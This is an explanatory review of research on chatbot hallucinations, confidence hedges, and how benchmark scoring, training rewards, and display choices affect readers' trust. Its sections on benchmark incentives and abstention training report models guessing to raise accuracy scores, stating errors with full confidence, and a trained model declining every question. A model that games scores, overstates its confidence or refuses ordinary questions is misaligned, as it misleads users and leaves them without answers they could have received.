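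Faithfulness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can remove them. They cite an experiment in which training models to confess misbehaviour worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations, and they conclude that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent. If the underlying confidence measure has an AUC of 0.79, a reader who relies on the hedges alone can't expect to tell right answers from wrong ones any better than that.

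### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks reward guessing, so a model may score higher by ignoring a usable measure of its own confidence. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses nothing, and the model is 60% likely to be right about a date, guessing scores 0.6 points on average. Even picking a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, would raise the model's expected score.

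Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for an error. "I don't know" still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gets the best score by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise. The model that is 60% sure of the date would score as follows:

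| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2; its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams work this way, including India's engineering entrance exams and, in the past, the American SAT.

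Of the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, the older answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and the newer answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, which earns 0, though neither had been told about a penalty.

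In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise. All four models made fewer errors, but they also got fewer questions right, because the first answer is sometimes correct when the second contradicts it. A developer who wants to top an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason not to use this method, though the experiment doesn't show how often developers make decisions on that basis.

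### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested declined more often as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a program that always outputs "I don't know".

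Moon found that smaller open models hardly responded to the threshold. The experiment used four families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each at three stages of post-training. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, models also declined less often at the higher threshold. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no consistent level of confidence could justify.

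Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. These are small models, and the frontier models in the other experiment did move in the right direction. Larger models can still stray far from the instruction. In an experiment Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

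A developer can also have a separate program compute P(True), correct it and show the answer only if the corrected value exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers shown. In Moon's experiment, this method did better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon worked out the correction on the same questions. When Moon worked out the correction on one trivia set and applied it to another, the method did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75.

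### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, training rewards guessing just as benchmarks do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that makes the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and adds a penalty for the gap between q and the result. The reward is:

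Reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is called the Brier score, and forecasters have used it since 1950. If the model that is 60% likely to be right states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, which is the most it can get. In general, a model with a probability p of being right does best by stating p, and its expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct than by giving a bad answer with suitably low confidence. The paper reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration.

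*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives a model some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward, like the threshold, determines when declining earns more than answering. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.9 and a wrong answer earns 0, declining earns more on average whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. Moon cites a 2026 experiment showing that this kind of training can produce a model that declines every question.

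Developers can train a model on written examples of good hedging. Yona and colleagues point out that the right hedge depends on what the particular model can answer, which changes during training while the examples stay the same. An example that attaches "I don't know" to a fact the model gets right trains it to express more uncertainty than it has.

Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained one small model to answer or decline according to the threshold, but adding a single line to the prompt made it stop declining. Someone testing a chatbot with one wording could therefore misjudge how it will respond to readers who use another.

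### Current models and developers' guidelines

Newer models seem to decline to answer more often, though the figures are rough. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark right, a record at the time. It gave a wrong answer instead of declining on nearly nine in ten of the others. That would make about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and a score of about 19, because the benchmark subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

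GPT-6 Astra scored 44, and since no model on the list got more than 67% right, it got at most 23% wrong. If the figures for GPT-5.5 are correct, OpenAI's newer model gave far fewer wrong answers, and greater knowledge isn't the only reason. Of the questions it failed to get right, it gave wrong answers to at most seven in ten, compared with nearly nine in ten for GPT-5.5. However, these scores measure whether a model declines to answer, and a model that declines more often may still state its remaining errors with full confidence.

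OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1. For example, a model that is 60% confident should answer if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75. In its summary of the research, OpenAI asks benchmark designers to penalize confident errors more than uncertainty and to give partial credit for expressing doubt appropriately.

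A single confidence threshold for answering would be hard to defend, because the harm an error does depends on how the reader uses the answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with an invented weight limit for a lift. A chatbot often has no information about whether someone wants a date for a pub quiz or for a court filing. Partly for this reason, Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to declining to answer, since "probably 2001" lets the reader decide whether to check. They recognize that users may find constant hedging tiresome, and suggest attaching the doubt to the particular date or line of code that is uncertain.

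## Experiments on readers shown hedges, highlights or sources

A hedge such as "probably 2001" might prompt readers to look up the year, or it might only make them trust the chatbot a little less, whether its answer is right or wrong. Experimenters can distinguish these effects by counting how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If a signal lowers both rates equally, it has reduced people's trust in the system without helping them judge its answers.

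### Hedges in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group of 114 had no AI, while the other three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. The first of these groups (104 people) saw no hedges. In the second (92 people), half of the answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third (94 people), half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

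| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two rows don't average exactly to the second.)

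First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by six percentage points and raised accuracy by nine, and both differences were statistically significant. People improved on questions the AI got wrong and did no worse on those it got right, so the hedges did more than lower trust in the AI.

Random hedges could help because they prompted people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web to check 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People who search are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one.

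Much of the benefit extended to answers without a hedge. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Reading "I'm not sure" in some answers apparently made them warier of the rest.

Hedging could also make unhedged errors more believable, because readers may take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is reliable. There was no evidence of this in the impersonal group, which was correct on 33% of unhedged wrong answers, the same as the group without hedges. But unhedged answers in the experiment were no more reliable than hedged ones, so participants couldn't have learned to trust them more. Users of a chatbot that usually hedged in the right places would learn to do so, and might then find its unhedged errors more convincing.

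Kim and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. Impersonal hedges did not differ significantly from either no hedges or first-person hedges in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had, if anything, the larger effect on the answer it was attached to. It lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

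Participants' explanations of the hedges may account for this pattern. In the first-person group, 21% attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. Someone who blames the AI has a reason to doubt its other answers too. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, cites the experiment in support of first-person hedges but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

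People searching without AI did best, because the AI was wrong half the time. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate system, it would have to be right more than about 75% of the time without hedges, or about 58% with first-person hedges, for its users to do better than people searching on their own.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

Readers can use links to check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, then gave 308 others eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in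 Brazil. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, presumably because the questions were chosen to be misleading. Explanations raised agreement with both. Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, as a signal that improves judgement should.

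People did better with links alone only because Theta made so many mistakes. If the same rates held for a system that was right more than about 57% of the time, people would do better with both links and an explanation. The links were also unusually good, since they were all real and relevant and mostly led to accurate information.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, and at least one link was opened for 26% of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got most questions wrong, but they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't open one. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

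When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Invented links might well reassure readers in the same way, but readers couldn't use them to discover the mistake.

Some readers seem to treat a list of links as evidence without opening any of them. In the 2024 experiment, participants said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31–35%. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

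Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. People still agreed with these self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them.

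### Marking words, arguments or whole answers

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't tell the reader which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed signals work better. They gave 192 Americans, most of them graduates, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open links or use a search panel beside the answer. Each of four groups had 48 people:

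- **No marking:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing how uncertain the model had said it was about the entire response.
- **Relations:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

Shading raised the share of the time people agreed with the AI from 67.4% without any marking to 73.0% (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people accepted more of the AI's answers but were no better at telling which were right.

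People shown the diagram checked less. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no marking (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2% (odds ratio 0.81). They agreed with the AI no more often than that group, but were less sure of their own final answers. Their confidence averaged 3.96 out of 5 instead of 4.25, a standardized difference (d) of −0.40, or four tenths of the typical spread in ratings. The bar for the whole answer also lowered confidence, to 4.09 (d = −0.23), but did not significantly change agreement or checking.

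None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. People shown the diagram checked less but were about as accurate, so the extra checking in the other groups may have achieved little. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading reassures readers about individual words, and that readers rely on the diagram instead of checking the answer elsewhere. Because the diagram presents arguments on both sides, readers may feel they have already heard the case against the answer. Shading also has the usual weakness of token probabilities, which can be low simply because other wordings would fit equally well.

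The experiment can't establish that the level of detail caused the differences, because each display also had its own design and way of measuring uncertainty, a choice the researchers defend as realistic. They also didn't correct the model's estimates, which are often overconfident, so even an ideal display might not have exposed many errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. The effect of highlighting on agreement evidently varies.

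### Confidence labels and what readers take them to mean

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American users of AI each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some versions contained errors, such as advice to water the plant every day.

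Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons showing sources, or sources with a sentence that sounded sure or doubtful. They rated the answer, found out whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Before they found out, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. In the same groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The marking was unrelated to whether an answer was correct, but it affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small (d of about 0.16). The marking raised or lowered ratings of right and wrong answers alike. Unlike the medical questions in the 2024 experiment, this task gave readers who doubted an answer little reason to search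 for a better one.

The choice between labels, percentages and sources mattered even less, accounting for under 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the choice made no significant difference to their trust, though they trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.94). Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a label, so this result doesn't show that labels are unimportant for readers who never learn whether the answer is right.

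People lost more trust in the chatbot after high-confidence errors than after low-confidence ones, and Warren and colleagues recommend labelling answers cautiously. The effect was small. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one (d = 0.11). People initially viewed high-confidence answers more favourably, so part of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point.

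The same researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and found that they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the large experiment people initially trusted answers with percentages least.

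Words have the same problem. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases:

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Responses to "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" differed by 28 points, which few writers would expect. A developer might use either phrase to express a confidence of 0.8, but readers could behave very differently depending on which one they saw. People also responded differently to the same phrase, since "pretty sure" was enough for about half of them. They may have understood it differently, or agreed on its meaning but differed in how much risk they would accept.

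### The case for imitating human doubt

Ulmer and colleagues argue that chatbots should express doubt more as people do, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. Because chatbots already converse like people, readers will interpret their words much as they would a person's and take a flat statement as a sign of knowledge. Openly vague words like "probably" also suit doubts that nobody can measure precisely, since a figure like "65%" suggests that someone has worked it out.

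They want a chatbot to use the same phrases for the same level of confidence in every conversation, and to explain why it is unsure. They would also like it to adapt to each user's knowledge and tolerance for risk. These aims could conflict if a phrase came to mean different things to different people, though a chatbot could still be consistent with each user.

People prefer to express doubt in words but to receive it in numbers, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues cite. People also found "it is 60% certain" more trustworthy than "I am 60% certain", but found the second phrasing more agreeable and engaging.

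Critics worry that chatbots that imitate human hedging will gain trust they don't deserve. Speakers who hedge lose less credibility when they turn out to be wrong, and a chatbot that hedged at random might benefit in the same way. Kim and colleagues also warn that someone could add hedges to false claims to make them more persuasive.

Ulmer and colleagues don't want chatbots to seem more human, but they think conversation inevitably has some of this effect and that better hedges would reduce the harm. The 2024 experiment gives them some support. People rated the AI about equally humanlike with first-person hedges (3.00 out of 5), impersonal hedges (3.13) and none (3.07), and first-person hedges made them less willing to use it. But the experiment was a single session of about 20 minutes, which is too short to rule out a gradual effect. A few participants were suspicious of the hedges, and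 one thought the AI used them "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

The objection is strongest against chatbots that copy only the wording of human doubt. If a chatbot hedges more often when it is more likely to be wrong, readers have good reason to take its hedges seriously, and the trust it gains is at least partly deserved.

### Artificial pauses and visible reasoning

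Designers could imitate spoken hesitation as well as written hedges. A voice assistant might say "um" before a year that may be wrong, marking the exact word that needs checking. But people may reveal doubt in their voices involuntarily because of mental effort, and speech software makes no such effort when it reads out an uncertain date. An artificial "um" is therefore closer to a written hedge, and can be no more informative than the confidence measure that triggers it.

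If listeners respond to synthetic voices as automatically as they do to human ones, fillers added to make the speech sound natural could lead them to doubt correct answers.

A delay before an answer would be even harder to interpret. Speakers in the quiz experiments tended to pause when they were unsure, but a chatbot may be slow because it is generating a long chain of reasoning, its servers are busy or the user has a poor connection. If the extra reasoning improves the answer, a reader who takes the delay as a sign of doubt would draw the wrong conclusion.

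Some chatbots display reasoning that contains phrases such as "wait" or "let me check that again". These phrases sound like a person noticing a mistake, but the displayed reasoning may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

Readers may assume that a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its ordinary explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions and links encouraged this impression. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected it. One of them argued that ChatGPT had been trained to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful. Readers may be even more likely to misread displayed reasoning, because it looks more like a record of thought.

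The word "wait" in a model's reasoning could be a useful cue even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. It could be a warning if answers whose reasoning contains it are wrong more often than others, or a good sign if it tends to come before a successful correction. A developer could check by comparing error rates for answers with and without it. The mixed results from conversation records don't settle whether readers use the cue well. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same right and wrong answers with and without the "wait" passages, and seeing whether the passages improve their judgement.

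### Hedges that people dislike or ignore

In the 2024 experiment, first-person hedges improved participants' accuracy the most but also made them less willing to use the AI. Willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 with none and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. People can see the hedges but seldom learn which errors they prevented. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have a reason to remove first-person hedges, despite the gain in accuracy.

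Readers may also learn to skip hedges if they see them every day, mostly on answers that turn out to be right. Kim and colleagues tested an AI that hedged half of its answers, but over only eight questions. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants already found the red shading distracting and called it "visual noise".

A developer can make hedges rarer, but only by leaving more errors unhedged. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If it hedges 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, it produces 440 hedges, 18% of them on wrong answers, and leaves 20 errors unhedged. If it hedges 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it produces 130 hedges, 31% of them on wrong answers. Readers might take these hedges more seriously, but 60 errors would be unhedged.

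## Trials of teaching readers when to trust AI text

Some wrong answers will appear without a hedge however a developer adjusts a model's hedging, and readers have to catch those themselves. Researchers have tried to teach people to do this with warnings, lessons about language models, and practice.

A lesson succeeds if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Making them more suspicious isn't enough. Some trials measure the difference with d′ ("d prime"), which, like AUC, is a measure of discrimination:

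d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a reader could take one of two lessons:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| After a lesson that only makes her suspicious | 50% | 16% | 1 |
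| After a lesson that helps her find errors | 84% | 16% | 2 |

If 100 of the next 1,000 answers are wrong, the first lesson makes a reader reject 34 more of the wrong answers but also 306 more of the right ones. She might accept that trade for drug doses, but she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the lesson makes her reject an extra 34% of each.

### Warnings

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment with messages about the risks of getting health information from language models. The messages lowered participants' general trust in the models by almost half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), and messages specifically about health lowered it further. Overall, the messages did not make participants more confident about when to rely on AI. Only those who already knew more about AI became more confident, while those who knew less lost more trust.

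The experiment may well have corrected some excessive trust, but trust and confidence were both self-reported, so the results don't show whether anyone got better at finding errors. A warning can also make readers doubt good and bad answers alike. For example, one respondent in Ryser and colleagues' survey felt insecure about every past AI answer after seeing an example of a hallucination.

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested whether encouraging distrust helps people who receive bad advice. According to TRR 318, the German research project they belong to, participants sorted images of geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The result may not apply to text, where a sceptical reader can look things up.

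Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tried to change which questions people ask. Their randomised trial analysed data from 592 Australian adults without a university education, some of whom saw a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health. Both versions made people less inclined to ask it riskier health questions, without changing their willingness to ask safer ones. This approach doesn't require people to spot errors in the answers. But the trial measured what people intended to do, and someone with a worrying symptom may still ask.

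### Lessons on how models work

A lesson can also explain why a language model makes mistakes, though students must still work out whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors either to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary, students who had read it also ignored more of the correct advice, so if anything they became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

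*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils also practised in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

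Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, though the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
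| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for choosing complete prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in d′ could easily be chance (p = 0.15), so the workshop may only have made pupils warier of suggested prompts. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence that it helped. Pupils in both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt was complete, and the effect was larger among those who had attended the workshop (p = 0.012). Attendees were also much more likely to ask a follow-up question.

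The comparison has two weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. And an answer to an incomplete prompt is usually vague or off the point, which is easier to notice than a precise but false date. Clerc and colleagues neither taught students to check facts against other sources nor tested them on it.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a lesson in which people play the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, the 141 people who took it rated their AI literacy higher than the 133 people in a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both groups' sessions covered AI's limitations.

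Self-rated literacy is a poor substitute for a test, though. In Clerc and colleagues' trial, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were unrelated to their final scores (r = 0.01). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and those with more AI literacy did so more than novices. This finding is a reason to be careful with the warning experiment, where the more literate participants felt surer of their decisions but nobody measured whether their confidence was justified. The ChatGPT study doesn't show that lessons cause overconfidence, because people who already know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways.

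### Practice with feedback

People might learn from experience when to trust a chatbot, if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that over the first four questions one version was always right, another was always wrong, and a third was right half the time. They used the fifth question to measure how much the model's record affected people's willingness to follow it.

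When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%.

An always-right model and an always-wrong one differ far more in reliability than any chatbots people will use. In the first experiment, with 123 psychology students, the results were less clear for the model that was right half the time. It shifted people's confidence less than the always-right model did, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they persuaded people. The half-right model also did not differ significantly from the always-wrong one on either measure. Four questions are probably too few to learn much about an adviser that is sometimes right.

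Participants also learned only how reliable the adviser was overall, not which of its answers to doubt. To learn that, readers would need feedback that shows a pattern in the errors, for example that the chatbot gets dates wrong more often than definitions.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports some learning of this kind. People judged an AI's answers over repeated trials, with a confidence signal beside each answer. Their sensitivity (d′) rose in all four versions of the experiment, including ones in which the AI's confidence was distorted or reversed, so that high confidence went with wrong answers. However, these participants had a number to learn from, while readers of ordinary AI text have only the wording, which may contain no pattern worth learning.

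Jones and colleagues point out that timely feedback is often unavailable in practice. A programmer gets it when code fails to run, but someone who asks why a medieval king lost a battle may never get any.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision. One example is asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which means they will at least notice when the two answers differ. The researchers found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI.

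A reader who answers a question before seeing the AI's answer still has to decide which one to believe. Jones and colleagues' participants answered every question before they talked to the model, and the always-wrong model still persuaded many of them. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz on countries' populations, people also answered first, and seeing ChatGPT's supposed choices left them exactly as accurate as before. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, and such a group might have done worse. But answering first does not give people the knowledge to tell which answer is right when theirs differs from the model's.

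### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it, instead of studying the page itself for signs of quality. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described it in a 2019 paper on how people evaluate digital information. It should suit AI text because it does not depend on the fluency and tone that make wrong answers convincing. Readers can look up who runs an unfamiliar website, but a chatbot's answer has no author to look up, so they have to search for the claim itself instead.

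There seem to be no randomised trials yet of teaching lateral reading to chatbot users. The closest evidence is about people who check the sources a chatbot supplies. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, when a fictional AI gave wrong answers, people who opened a link did better than those who didn't, but still got most of the questions wrong.

Results from physicians are more worrying. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help, and rated whether the sources it cited supported its answer. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation raised the rate at which they adopted the model's answer from 34% to 77%. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, it cut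 the rate at which they resisted the model's answer from 92% to 35%.

Some of these physicians may have found a source supportive because they already leaned towards the answer, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Changing one's mind after reading a medical source can also be reasonable. Still, the results suggest that a lesson in checking sources could backfire if students learn only to confirm that the cited page agrees with the chatbot. They also need to look for pages the chatbot did not choose.

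### Physicians who had taken a course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual resources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

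Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations and averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

After 20 hours of training, far more than most readers will ever get, physicians in the trial were still open to considerable harm from bad advice in their own subject. This doesn't prove that the course failed. Everyone in the trial had taken it, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost 23 points, 40 or 10.

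Lack of effort is probably part of the problem, but not all of it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study using a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People without AI got 27% right, and people with it got 9%. Paying participants for accuracy raised the score with AI from 9% to 16%, which recovered less than half of the loss.

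### Kubsch's proposal

Kubsch thinks lessons about AI miss the most important ability. He argues that readers automatically compare a claim with what they already believe, and that a contradiction or poor fit gives them a signal that something may be wrong. He wants to teach vigilance, by which he means the disposition to act on that signal even when the prose sounds confident. Readers might do so by thinking harder, asking a teacher, reading laterally or leaving the question open.

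This would explain why literacy lessons can fail. A pupil may know that chatbots hallucinate, and may feel that something is wrong with an answer about energy, but still accept it because it sounds like physics. Kubsch compares AI literacy to equipment and vigilance to the decision to use it.

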